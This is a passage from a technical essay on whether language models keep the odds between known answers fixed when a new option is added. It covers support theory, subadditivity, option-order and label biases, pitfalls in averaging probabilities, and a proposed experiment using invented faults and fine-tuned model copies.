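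This explains only a small part of Johnson's example. If "not at all important" had 2%, moving it would give 84% and 9%, or odds of 9.3 to 1, a shift of −0.25 nats. For the smaller figure to reach 15%, the removed answer would have needed to contribute 8%, but Johnson says it had attracted "only minimal weight". "Very important" would also have stayed at 84%. Supposing that the model spreads the words evenly over the range doesn't help either, because the top answer would then cover the top third instead of the top quarter and should gain probability.

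Some scale words are also vague on their own. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn eleven probability words into numbers from 0 to 100. The models put the words in the same order as people do. They disagreed most about "possible", which averaged about 51, compared with 37 for people. The word plausibly means something near the middle on a scale of "unlikely, possible, likely", but it covers almost everything on a scale of "impossible, possible, certain". The models saw one word at a time, so the study does not show how much the other words on a scale affect the number a model gives.

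Defining each answer by a range of numbers would fix its meaning, but a model also has to be able to use the scale. Johnson reduced ten-point scales to two answers after finding that LaMDA and PaLM, the two Google model families in the thesis, could not spread probability sensibly over ten points.

### Splitting an option into named parts

Adding a bottom answer to a scale splits an existing answer, which makes it a case of refinement. Psychologists have long known that splitting can change people's probabilities. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *support theory*, from 1994, holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a degree of support, *s*. The judged probability that A rather than B is true is

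P(A rather than B) = s(A)/(s(A) + s(B))

Two descriptions of the same event can have different support. "An electrical fault" may have less support than "a flat battery or some other electrical fault", because naming a part draws attention to it. Judging the two parts separately may increase their total support further. The probabilities of the parts then add up to more than the probability of the whole, a pattern called *subadditivity*.

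The economists David Ahn and Haluk Ergin built a related idea into a theory of choice in 2010. In their theory, the person faces a list of events that together cover every possibility, and each event has a weight *v*:

P(E given the list) = v(E) / (sum of *v* over the list)

This is Luce's formula, but the values of *v* for an option's parts need not sum to the value for the whole option. Suppose an electrical fault has a weight of 6, a fuel problem 3 and "something else" 1. The electrical fault is then split into a flat battery, with a weight of 5, and any other electrical fault, with a weight of 4, so the two parts total 9 rather than 6.

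| | Electrical fault, in total | Fuel problem | Something else | Odds of electrical to fuel | Odds of fuel to something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| After, reverse Bayesianism | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| After, Ahn and Ergin | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

Both theories preserve the odds between events that the new list doesn't split, but they differ on the event it does split. Under reverse Bayesianism, the probabilities of the parts add up to the event's old probability. Under the other theory, the parts in this example have a combined weight of 9, up from 6 for the whole event, which raises the event's log odds against any unsplit event by 0.41 nats. The theories would agree if the parts had weights of 4 and 2.

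In Ahn and Ergin's theory, naming a new cause splits "something else" and doesn't change the odds between the causes already named. A test that only adds a separate option therefore cannot tell the theories apart. To do that, an experimenter has to split one of the two options whose odds are being compared and add up its parts.

People do not always judge an event more probable when its parts are named. Wisniewski and co-workers found no such increase, and the judged probability fell when the named part was untypical. So naming an obscure electrical fault might make an electrical fault of any kind seem less likely.

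### Tests of splitting in current models

In their yes/no test of Jev, where exactly one of three labels (X, Y or Z) was right, Li and colleagues also looked for two patterns that support theory predicts. Jev showed the first, subadditivity. It gave "the label is either Y or Z" a probability that was on average 0.137 lower than the sum of those it gave Y and Z separately. Jev did not show the second, in which naming the parts of an option raises its probability. It gave "either Y or Z" 0.050 less than "not X", although the two mean the same thing here. Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, also gave "either Y or Z" less than "not X", by 0.063, when the researchers read its probabilities from the first token of its answer.

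Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, tested the same idea on lists of options. They used 1,050 items and 3,427 merged options to study d3, a family of decision models that answer questions about images. In one item, the question is where a guitar is relative to a dog. The smallest d3 model gives the right answer, "upper left", a probability of 0.98. When the list merges "upper left" and "bottom right" into one option, that option gets only 0.31 and the model picks "center".

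The smallest model, an extreme case, gave merged options 11.5 points less on average than the sum of their members. In 31% of cases, it gave the merged option at least 5 points less than its most probable member alone, which is incoherent because a merged option must be at least as probable as each of its members. The largest model, with 26 billion parameters, still fell short of the sum by 5.4 points on average.

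The researchers also measured each merged option's strength, which is its probability divided by the total probability of the unmerged options. In the smallest model, the geometric mean of the original options' strengths predicted the merged option's strength far better than their sum did. Suppose A has a probability of 0.5, B 0.2 and D 0.3. Merging A and B should give the merged option odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1, over D. The geometric mean gives about 1.05 to 1. Splitting the merged option again would then change the odds by 0.8 nats, without anyone learning anything about A, B or D.

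Adding or dropping a whole option changed the answers less. Noh and colleagues measured the change by total variation distance, the amount of probability that must move to turn one set of answers into the other. To check independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), they compared only the options on both lists, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one.

| Smallest d3 model | Merging or splitting options | Adding an unrelated option | Dropping an option |
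|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.8 points | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Fine-tuned on right answers | 19.3 | 10.4 | 12.3 |
| Fine-tuned on regrouped lists | 5.8 | 4.5 | 5.2 |

Some of this is sensitivity to the order of the options, since just reordering the original model's list moved 5.5 points. But when the researchers sorted the options alphabetically, which removes that sensitivity, adding an option still moved 4.1 points and dropping one moved 5.5.

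Ordinary fine-tuning made the results worse for every kind of change, although it raised accuracy from 60.8% to 66.6%. The last row shows the researchers' method, CORE. It trains the model on each question with the options reordered, merged, split, dropped or added, and derives all the targets from one distribution. A merged option's target is the sum of its members' targets. When an option is missing, CORE rescales the remaining targets in proportion, which is the ratio rule. CORE raised accuracy to 67.1%. The improvement carried over to merged options worded in other ways, such as "either X or Y", but less well to "X / Y".

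Noh and colleagues listed the members of every merged option in their study and did not try a broader description such as "left half". They therefore did not test whether an event gains probability when a list gives its parts instead of its general name. As of early December 2026, no study appears to have tested this with the probabilities that current chatbots state in words or numbers.

### How coherent are stated probabilities?

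Stated probabilities need not sum to one unless the model makes them do so. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

These sums were often positive, as they are in people. The larger models came closer to zero, but none reached it.

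Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with a model of human judgment in which a person draws a few samples from memory and combines them with a prior. The prior pulls every answer towards 0.5. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, get the same average pattern from noise alone. They suppose that a person counts remembered cases of an event, but misreads each case with probability *d*. The average stated probability is then

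stated P = d + (1 − 2d) × P

If an event has *n* separate parts, the stated probabilities of the parts add up to (*n* − 1) × *d* more than the stated probability of the whole event. This produces subadditivity without any change in support, and the stated probabilities of an event and its opposite still add up to 1.

The formula also has a consequence for reverse Bayesianism. Suppose a model's beliefs obey the rule exactly and a new option takes 0.7 of the probability. With *d* at 0.1, the stated odds nevertheless move:

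| | A | B | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 to 1 |
| Beliefs after | 0.18 | 0.09 | 2 to 1 |
| Stated before | 0.58 | 0.34 | 1.71 to 1 |
| Stated after | 0.24 | 0.17 | 1.42 to 1 |

The shift is −0.18 nats. If the new option's share were only 0.2, the shift would be −0.03 nats. This kind of drift always moves the odds towards even and grows with the new option's share, so an experimenter could recognise it by adding options of different strengths.

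Newer models are much more coherent. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) found that GPT-5's judgments followed probability theory more closely than people's did. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave seven recent models a harder test. In one type of question, a source with a known track record reports that a claim is true. The model must state four probabilities, each in a separate conversation: that the claim is true, that the source is careful, that the claim is true if the source is careful, and that the claim is true if the source is careless. By the law of total probability, the first number should equal the average of the last two, weighted by how likely the source is to be careful.

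GPT-6.1 Sol missed by an average of 0.08 nats of log-odds and Claude Opus 5.5 by 0.12, both less than 2 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, missed by 0.37. The models did best when the prompt gave every number and worst when they had to turn words like "usually" into numbers for claims with several parts.

This is the closest available check on whether splitting a problem changes a frontier model's stated probabilities, but Potash never changed a list of rival answers. The results do show how noisy a ratio test would be. Across rewordings of the questions, the gap between the direct and the combined answer varied with a standard deviation of 0.16 nats for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.34 for Claude Opus 5.5. A shift of 0.2 nats after adding one option could easily come from wording, unless the experimenter averaged over many questions and phrasings.

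### Why token odds and stated odds can disagree

An experimenter with access to a model's token probabilities can avoid asking it for numbers. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured how the log-odds between two answers changed when a piece of evidence appeared in the text. Under Bayes' theorem, this change should equal the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which they calculated from the probability the model gave to the evidence after each answer. They used odds because there is no complete list of possible answers.

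The expected and observed changes were correlated, at 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.74 for a 15-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. But every model's odds changed too little. In the models with published figures, the slope was between 0.30 and 0.48, so evidence that should have quadrupled the odds multiplied them by only about 1.5 to 2. All were base models without chat training. If the same held when an added option was a genuine clue, token odds would change less than the clue warranted.

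Token probabilities also describe what a model will write, which may differ from how likely it takes something to be. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in ten open models. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was given the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff on surgical wards and elsewhere. The rates implied that an employee called Sam had about a 15% chance of burnout and an 11% chance of anxiety. When asked to pick the probability of anxiety from a list, the model gave the right answer a probability of 99.96%. But when it had to complete a sentence about what Sam was "most likely to suffer from", it gave anxiety a probability of 99.08%, even though burnout was more likely.

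The model is wrong to choose anxiety, but an extreme probability is reasonable here because the task is to name the most likely condition. A perfect reasoner would put nearly all its probability on burnout. Token odds of about 100 to 1 therefore don't mean that the model considers anxiety 100 times as likely as burnout. If adding another condition to the statistics made the model switch from one name to the other, the token odds would change greatly even if its stated estimates for both stayed the same.

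Two ways of reading a model's probabilities can err in opposite directions, even on yes/no questions. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label was X and, separately, whether it was not X. The two "yes" probabilities should add up to 1. When they were read from the first token, their sum averaged 0.74, and the model leaned towards "no" on both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. When the model stated its probabilities as numbers, the sum averaged 1.05.

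The stated numbers were also coarse, with 70% of the 960 answers at either 0.05 or 0.95. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models asked for a single probability tend to answer near the ends of the scale. Coarse answers can hide a real shift or create a false one. If a belief rises from 0.70 to 0.74, a shift of 0.2 nats, a model that answers in steps of 0.1 gives 0.7 both times. If beliefs of 0.10 and 0.05 fall proportionally, to 0.07 and 0.035, a model that rounds to the nearest 0.05 gives 0.05 for both, and the stated odds change from 2:1 to 1:1.

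Stated odds can also hold because the model sees its earlier answers and scales them all down in proportion. This shows only that the model can rescale a list of numbers, and has little to do with belief. Asking for the second set of probabilities in a fresh conversation removes the earlier numbers, but a model that reasons before answering can still work out a consistent set. A first-token readout records the model's probabilities before any such calculation.

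## How option order can create or hide a change in the odds

Adding an option to a list makes the prompt longer and can move the old options to different positions, which often changes their letters. Any of these changes can alter a language model's odds, so an experiment can find a shift that the new possibility itself did not cause.

### Letters and places

Two studies from 2023 measured these effects in models that are now old. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models. Llama 30B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, rose from 53% to 68% when the right answer was always first, and fell to 41% when it was always last.

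The researchers then separated *label bias*, a preference for certain letters, from *position bias*, a preference for certain places in the list. When they shuffled the letters, so that the second option might be marked "D", the models still favoured some letters about as much as before. Removing the letters usually reduced the imbalance. They concluded that label bias was the main cause and that position bias varied with the model and the task. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options had been shuffled did not help.

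Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, looked for the best and worst option order for each question. The accuracy gap between the best and worst orders ranged from about 13 to 75 percentage points in GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT. They suggest that order matters most when a model is uncertain between its top two or three answers. This complicates a ratio test, which works best on those questions.

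The next table shows how such a bias could affect the car example. Suppose the model's log-odds of "flat battery" to "empty tank" are 0.69 (2 to 1), and listing an option first, second or third adds 0.6, 0.2 or 0 nats to its score.

| List | Log-odds of battery to tank | Odds | Apparent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, tank | 1.09 | 3.0 to 1 | – |
| Battery, tank, starter | 1.09 | 3.0 to 1 | 0 |
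| Battery, starter, tank | 1.29 | 3.6 to 1 | +0.20 |
| Starter, battery, tank | 0.89 | 2.4 to 1 | −0.20 |

Listing the options alphabetically does not solve the problem. "Faulty starter" would come between "empty tank" and "flat battery" and move the battery from second place to third. As *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026) points out, sorting makes the order predictable but does not remove the model's bias towards certain positions. Putting the new option last keeps the old ones in place, but a longer list may change the size of the bias.

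Recent models have the same weakness. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, shuffled the options in five benchmarks and counted how often the top answer changed. The rate was 5.3% for Jev, 13.2% for GPT-6 Luna and 30.6% for Laya. The rate also rises with the number of options. For Qwen3-8B on messages to a bank, it rose from 4.7% with two options to 17.0% with twenty. Position bias also led most of the models in Buchanan and Foster's study to favour one of two identical portfolios.

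Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, report a larger decline. They compared a model's average accuracy with the share of questions it got right in every order they tried. For OpenAI's Decisions service, that share was 97.8% of average accuracy with 4 options, but only 44.2% with 151. However, they tried as many orders as there were options, so the longest list also had far more chances to produce a mistake. The results from Huang and colleagues are better evidence that order sensitivity grows with the number of options, because they used one shuffle at every length.

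### Balancing the orders

An experimenter can cancel the bias by running each list in several orders. *Matched orderings*, which swap A and B and leave everything else in place, require the fewest runs. Rajput and colleagues used them for Jev.

*Rotation* moves the first option to the end of the list until every option has been in every place once. *Full permutation* uses every possible order.

| Method | Runs for K options | K = 3 | K = 20 |
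|---|---|---|---|
| Matched orderings | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rotation | K | 3 | 20 |
| Rotation of the list and its reverse | 2K | 6 | 40 |
| Full permutation | K! | 6 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

To test all K rotations of a list of K options, the model has to read K² options in total, or 400 for a list of 20.

*AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that rotating the options removes the effect of order completely if each option's logit is the sum of a term for its content, c, and a term for its place, b. Over a full rotation, each option appears in every place once, so the average of b is the same for all options. Subtracting option B's average log-probability from option A's cancels this average and leaves c_A − c_B.

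Real models fit this description only roughly. Across eleven models, reversing a list of 20 options changed the top answer 33% of the time. After the researchers averaged over rotations, reversing the list still changed the answer in 14% of cases on one task and 18% on the other. With only two options, the rotations cover both possible orders, and reversing the list no longer changed the answer.

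Some order effects remain after rotation because rotation hardly changes which options are neighbours, or which of two options comes first. If A is directly before B in a list of 20, it is ahead of B in 19 of the 20 rotations. Suppose a model gives a bonus of 0.6 nats to whichever of the two comes first. With only A and B on the list, rotation cancels the bonus. With 20 options, A gets it 19 times and B once, so the average log-odds shift by 0.54 nats towards A, although nothing else has changed. An experimenter who rotated both lists could easily mistake this shift for an effect of the added options.

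Zhang (2026), in *IJev*, explains that the K! orders of K options fall into (K − 1)! groups, and that rotating a list reaches only the orders in one group. Three options have two groups, one for ABC and one for its reverse, so rotating both lists covers all six orders. With more options, rotating a list and its reverse misses some orders but still puts A ahead of B exactly half the time. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, measured how much the choice of group matters for questions with four options. They averaged over the rotations of each list and, separately, over those of its reverse. The two resulting answers differed for 19% of questions in one small Qwen model and 15% in another.

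Matched orderings correct for the bonus an option gets from being read first, but they leave the other options in place, and the arrangement of those options also matters. In a test with 20 options, Huang and colleagues kept Qwen3-8B's three strongest candidates in place and shuffled only the other 17. This changed the top answer 15.3% of the time, almost as often as a full shuffle (17.8%), even though the model gave those 17 options almost no probability when it scored each one alone. A ratio test on a long list therefore also needs several arrangements of the other options. Reshuffling a control group of lists without adding an option would show how much the odds move from rearrangement alone.

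### Methods that remove the effect of order

Some methods find a reliable top answer with less computation, but they are less useful for measuring odds. Zhang and colleagues, for example, stop rotating the options once one is far enough ahead, which took about 9 of 20 rotations in one test. When the rotation stops early, the options have not all appeared equally often in each position.

Huang and colleagues' method, *Runoff*, scores each option with a yes/no question and keeps a shortlist of at least three. It then ranks the shortlist by score and compares the options in every rotation of that ranking. With 20 options and a shortlist of four, the model reads 20 + 4² = 36 options instead of the 400 required by ordinary rotation. The method's answers do not depend on the original order, and with 20 options it was right 73.8% of the time, against 74.5% for ordinary rotation. But if a new option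 leaves the shortlist unchanged, the odds between the shortlisted options cannot change, so a ratio test would measure the effect of the shortlisting step. If the new option makes the shortlist, the odds can move.

Scoring each option separately removes the effect of order. Stekel (2026), in *Joint or Per-Option?*, compared this with joint scoring in small models. Reordering the options changed 12% to 23% of the answers from six models that used joint scoring, and none from the model that scored options separately. Separate scoring took 5 to 13 times as many passes because the model had to process the text again for every option.

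Separate scoring was also 2.8 points more accurate after about the same amount of training computation, but only when the models started from a version already trained to judge one text against one query. Otherwise, there was no clear difference. If a model was trained to read the options together, blocking information from passing between them can sharply reduce its accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues did this to Qwen2.5-7B, its accuracy on an 18-option question fell from 63% to 4%, which is no better than guessing.

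A model whose answers do not depend on option order may still fail the ratio test. It could score each option by comparing it with the others in the list, whatever their order. Adding an option could then change the scores of the known options and the odds between them, even though reordering the list would not.

### How averaging can create a shift

Even when the orders are balanced, the result depends on how the experimenter combines the probabilities from the different orders. Suppose a model gives A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in order 1 and 0.5 each in order 2. When C is added to the list, it takes half the probability in order 1 and none in order 2.

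| | A | B | C | Odds of A to B | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1, before | 0.80 | 0.20 | – | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| Order 2, before | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| Average probabilities, before | 0.65 | 0.35 | – | 1.86 to 1 | 0.62 |
| Order 1, after | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| Order 2, after | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| Average probabilities, after | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |

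The odds hold in both orders, but averaging the probabilities makes the log-odds appear to shift by −0.21 nats, about as much as an unrelated option shifted them in Jev. Averaging the two log-odds instead gives 0.69 before and after, correctly indicating no change.

Averaging probabilities creates the false shift because it weights each order by the total probability of A and B in that order. Before C is added, the two orders count equally. Afterwards, A and B total 0.5 in order 1 and 1 in order 2, so order 2 counts twice as much and moves the averaged odds towards even. The averaged odds hold if C gets the same share in every order, but a model with position bias will usually give C more in some positions than in others.

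Averaging can hide a real shift in the same way. If A and B had ended up with probabilities of 0.475 and 0.025 in order 1, their odds there would have risen from 4 to 1 to 19 to 1. The averaged probabilities would still give odds of 1.86 to 1, as before.

Averaging probabilities across option orders is common and is a reasonable way to find a model's best answer. Zheng and colleagues did it in their standard correction for order, and *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) did it over four orders for 18 models. Neither study measured how odds respond to a new option. Rajput and colleagues did measure this, but they averaged log-odds, so the flaw in averaging probabilities cannot explain their results.

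Opposite shifts in different orders still cancel out in the average log-odds, so it is worth reporting the shift in each order as well.

### Sampled answers and other mixtures

Counting sampled answers has the same flaw as averaging probabilities. If an experimenter cannot see the model's probabilities and collects 100 answers in each order, the model in the example picks A and B about 130 and 70 times before C is added, and 90 and 60 times afterwards. The odds therefore appear to fall from 1.86 to 1.5. Shuffling the options for every sample makes this harder to notice, because the order then changes from answer to answer. The experimenter has to record the order each time, calculate the log-odds separately for each order, and then average them. This takes many more samples, since an order in which the model never picks B gives no usable odds.

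The same effect can arise with different people, prompts or personas instead of different orders. Any mixture of choosers who each keep their odds fixed can show a shift in its overall odds if a new option appeals to some of them more than others. A model that reasons before answering may also be a mixture of this kind. Some of its chains of reasoning may favour A while others are neutral, and the model may choose C mostly after those that favour A. The final answers would then show a shift even if the odds held within each kind of chain. Fixing the order of the options would not prevent this, and sorting chains of reasoning into kinds would be much harder than sorting lists by order.

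However, averaging over orders cannot produce a false violation of regularity as long as A comes before B equally often with and without C. If adding C never raises A's probability in any order, it cannot raise the average either. Valkanova and Yordanov averaged over all the orders of the candidates in their hiring study, so an increase in the target's average share must reflect an increase in at least some orders. The odds calculated from those average shares could still be misleading.

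### Learning about C and D in either order

A person can also learn of new options in different orders, such as C and then D, or D and then C. If the odds between A and B hold at every step, the person ends with the same odds between them as at the start, whichever order occurs. The probabilities of C and D may still depend on the order.

An experimenter can test this with two conversations, mentioning C before D in one and D before C in the other. Both end with the same question and the same list of four options, so the options' positions, their letters and the list length are identical. The experimenter repeats both conversations with A and B swapped, then compares the average log-odds for the two orders. If the final odds of A to B are 2.4 to 1 in one order and 1.7 to 1 in the other, the gap is 0.34 nats, and the odds must have changed during at least one of the conversations.

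The test still works when hearing of C or D gives evidence about A and B, which would spoil an ordinary ratio test. Suppose hearing of C multiplies the odds of A to B by 1.5 and hearing of D multiplies them by 0.8, whichever comes first. Odds of 2 to 1 then become 2.4 to 1 in either order. The order itself must not be a clue, so the experimenter should choose it at random and tell the model that it was chosen that way.

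Passing is weaker evidence for the ratio rule than failing is against it. A model whose odds changed from 2 to 1 into 3 to 1 on both routes would pass while violating the rule. A failure could also come from word order rather than from learning in two steps. Mentioning C and D in a single sentence, in both orders, would help show which of these caused it.

The closest evidence concerns the order of worked examples placed before a question. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reports that, on MMLU, the probability of the right answer varied across random orders with an average standard deviation of 0.016, or about 0.06 nats in log odds for a probability near 0.5. The top answer usually stayed the same. This figure is only a rough guide to the effect the test would measure, because worked examples do not introduce rival answers and the figure compares the right answer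 with all the others combined. An effect that small would be hard to detect, since Potash found that rewording a question moved frontier models' estimates by considerably more.

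## How to test a possibility the model had not considered

A real test of reverse Bayesianism needs a possibility that the person or model being tested had not considered. Nearly all the options that researchers added in the tests of Jev, Laya and the portfolio and hiring models were things a language model already knew about. Economists have come closer to a real test with people. In *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) found no systematic departure from reverse Bayesianism when the changed situation kept elements of the old one. But when a change of regime was possible, participants eventually replaced their old view of the situation with a completely different one.

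### Two urn experiments

Becker and colleagues' 2022 working paper, which describes two experiments, gives the details of the first finding. In the first experiment, 344 students in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched an assistant draw 20 balls from an urn, putting each one back. The urn held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190, but the students did not know this. They estimated the probability of each prize. The experimenters then brought out a second urn, showed everyone one ball from it, and emptied it into the first. The second urn held 15 balls, all worth 15 tokens each in some sessions and 375 in others. The students then estimated the probabilities of all three prizes.

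The true probabilities of the old prizes fell from 0.40 and 0.60 to 0.32 and 0.48, so the odds between them stayed at 2 to 3.

Ideally, the surprise would come without warning and affect payments at once. But doing both could amount to deceiving the students, so the researchers split the two features between groups. They told one group that the urn contained "two and only two prizes". The surprise came after this group had named a price for a draw from the urn, too late to affect the payment for that answer. They told the other group that new balls might be added, and its payment for the same question depended on the changed urn. Becker and colleagues call the first kind of surprise only "reasonably unforeseeable", because a laboratory can hardly produce a truly unforeseeable one.

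Nobody asked these students about prizes they had not seen. Their estimates did not have to add up to 100%, and the researchers counted any shortfall as *residual probability*, the probability of everything else. Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 students left no residual, including 182 of the 193 who had just heard that new balls might arrive.

| What students heard | New prize | Students | Kept exactly the same ratio | Average change in ratio (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no change |
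|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only two prizes | 15 | 75 | 23 | −0.06 to 0.05 | 14.8 |
| Only two prizes | 375 | 75 | 12 | −0.06 to 0.14 | 6.6 |
| New balls may arrive | 15 | 93 | 23 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 9.7 |
| New balls may arrive | 375 | 100 | 10 | −0.04 to 0.05 | 16.4 |

The ratio here is the probability of 80 tokens divided by that of 190, and its true value was 0.67. A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times as likely if the average did not change as under the alternative the test assumes. The evidence for no average change is good in all four groups, although a rank test found a small but significant shift in the last one.

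In the second experiment, 174 students at Warwick each drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns, which contained two to four colours. After every draw, they estimated how many marbles there were of each colour they had seen, and how many there were in all the colours they had not seen. About a third still expected a new colour after the last draw. Becker and colleagues made nine comparisons of the ratios before and after a new colour appeared, and found no significant change after correcting for multiple tests. The evidence is weaker than in the first experiment, with Bayes factors from 1.6 to 9.5. Many students also left their old estimates unchanged, perhaps because a button let them fill in their previous answers.

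These results are about averages, but in the first experiment only 68 of 343 students kept exactly the same ratio. The widths of the intervals imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.2 to 0.4, which is at least 0.3 nats for a ratio of 0.67. A few extreme answers probably inflate this figure, and the students gave each estimate only once, so nobody can separate real shifts from noise. Still, Jev would have nearly passed the same kind of test, because the shifts from an unrelated option mostly cancelled out. A test for language models should report the size of the shifts as well as their average.

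### Did the students misjudge the unseen colours?

Becker and colleagues also checked the residual in the second experiment. A new colour was part of "all other colours" until it appeared. If its appearance taught the students nothing else, the estimate for that colour plus the new residual should equal the old residual. Instead, the total was 1.2 to 1.5 times the old residual when the second colour appeared, and 2.2 to 2.3 times when the fourth did. They see this as the unpacking error that support theory predicts. They argue that learning should matter less later in the sequence, but the excess grew.

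However, De Morgan's rule for predicting new colours, which satisfies reverse Bayesianism, also gives a growing excess. In the earlier example with the green ball, the total for colours not seen in the first nine draws rises from 1/10 to 2/11, a factor of 1.8. After *T* draws, the factor is

2(T + 1)/(T + 2)

which is 1.33 when the new colour appears on the second draw and approaches 2 in a long sequence. Much of the excess could therefore be sensible learning, since drawing a new colour is evidence that new colours are common. Merely naming an option in a prompt provides no such evidence, so an excess there would be harder to excuse.

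### Finding something new to a language model

The proposed design below for language models combines the surprises from the urn experiments with the controls from the Jev study.

We would learn little from giving a model the urn task. Becker and colleagues first released the paper in 2020, so a recent model's training data probably include it, and keeping a ratio fixed is easy arithmetic once the model knows the right answer. The test needs a question without counts and a C that the model could not have expected. There are three ways to get one.

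The easiest method is to invent a setting. Suppose we give a model a short manual for a made-up pump and a description of a breakdown. The known options are a worn seal (A) and a blocked intake (B). The new option (C) is "coolant bloom", an invented fault in which the coolant turns to gel near strong magnets. No training text mentions coolant bloom, but coolants, gels and magnets all appear in training text, so a model might still generate a similar explanation on its own.

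Real discoveries made after the model's training data ends, such as a new disease or software flaw, are more natural test cases. The experimenter has to turn off web search and cannot rely on the official cut-off date, because later rounds of training may include newer texts. A new disease also belongs to a familiar category. If the model had already allowed for "some other virus", naming the virus only refines that possibility.

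Fine-tuning gives the most control. The experimenter makes two copies of an open model and trains one on texts about coolant bloom and the other on equally long texts about a different invented fault, "rotor frost". Each fault is then new to only one copy, and both copies answer the same questions. Any peculiarity of coolant bloom that moves the odds will affect both copies. The texts should describe the faults without presenting them as answers to the test questions, because training a model to answer C usually shifts the odds between A and B by itself. Each copy also needs its own baseline.

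### Checking what the model can think of

Before measuring odds, the experimenter should ask the model what might have caused the breakdown, without listing options. Each answer should come from a new conversation, and some prompts should ask for as many as fifty causes. If C never appears in 300 answers, its true rate is probably below 1% (the upper end of a 95% interval is about 3/300). The copy trained on coolant bloom should name it at least sometimes.

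Someone also has to check the answers for paraphrases of C and for broader descriptions that include it. For example, "the coolant thickened" covers coolant bloom even though it does not mention magnets. If the model writes out its reasoning in the main test, it should do so in this check too, since it might think of C along the way.

The check separates *unforeseeable* events from *unforeseen* ones, a distinction Becker and colleagues make. An event is unforeseeable if a person lacks the information needed to imagine it, and unforeseen if they could have imagined it but did not, or if they gave it zero probability. Coolant bloom is close to unforeseeable for the copy that never read about it. A faulty starter motor could at most be unforeseen, because a model that leaves it out of a list of fifty causes can still explain what it is.

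Even a model that cannot name C may have included it in the probability it gave to "something else". Becker and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their experiments, where a student who expected more colours might have been thinking of blue or red and been surprised by purple. They suggest asking people to list every event they expect. This is easier with a language model, which can be asked hundreds of times without its earlier answers affecting the later ones.

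### Four lists and a filler

The main comparison crosses two factors, whether the copy already knew of C and whether C is on the list. It also needs a filler, an option as long as C that cannot be the answer. In the car example, "faulty reading lamp" could be the filler for "faulty starter motor". Without a filler, the experimenter could mistake the effect of a longer list for the effect of a discovery. Rajput and colleagues found an effect of list length in Jev, and *Rigel-Ladon* found one in Laya.

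The filler for coolant bloom should also have an invented name, such as "casing shimmer", defined as a harmless change of colour. The training texts about coolant bloom should also describe casing shimmer, so that each copy of the model is trained on both terms or neither. The prompt then defines whichever term is on the list, using about the same number of words for either one.

The next table uses made-up log-odds of A to B, averaged over matched orders of the options.

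| | A, B, something else | Filler added | C added | C minus filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that knew of C | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.89 | +0.05 |
| Copy that did not | 0.72 | 0.87 | 1.22 | +0.35 |

Adding C moves the second copy's log-odds by 0.50 nats. The filler accounts for 0.15 of this, and another 0.05 appears even when C is familiar. Only the remaining 0.30 is evidence about how the model handles a discovery. The filler alone is not a sufficient control because it takes almost no probability, while C may take a lot.

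In *Belief Repair After Neglected Events*, the economists Bossaerts and Vizard (2026) registered an experiment that uses a similar control with people. Participants see two changes to how a list describes the possible states, one informative and one that only relabels the states. The researchers compare the beliefs participants report after each change, and aim for 80 usable participants.

Subtracting averages removes only the part of the filler's effect with a consistent direction. To compare the sizes of the shifts, the experimenter has to subtract mean squares, after removing noise with the squared-excess statistic. If C shifts the odds by 0.25 nats (RMS) and the filler by 0.20, the extra shift is √(0.0625 − 0.04), or 0.15 nats, assuming it is unrelated to the filler's shift.

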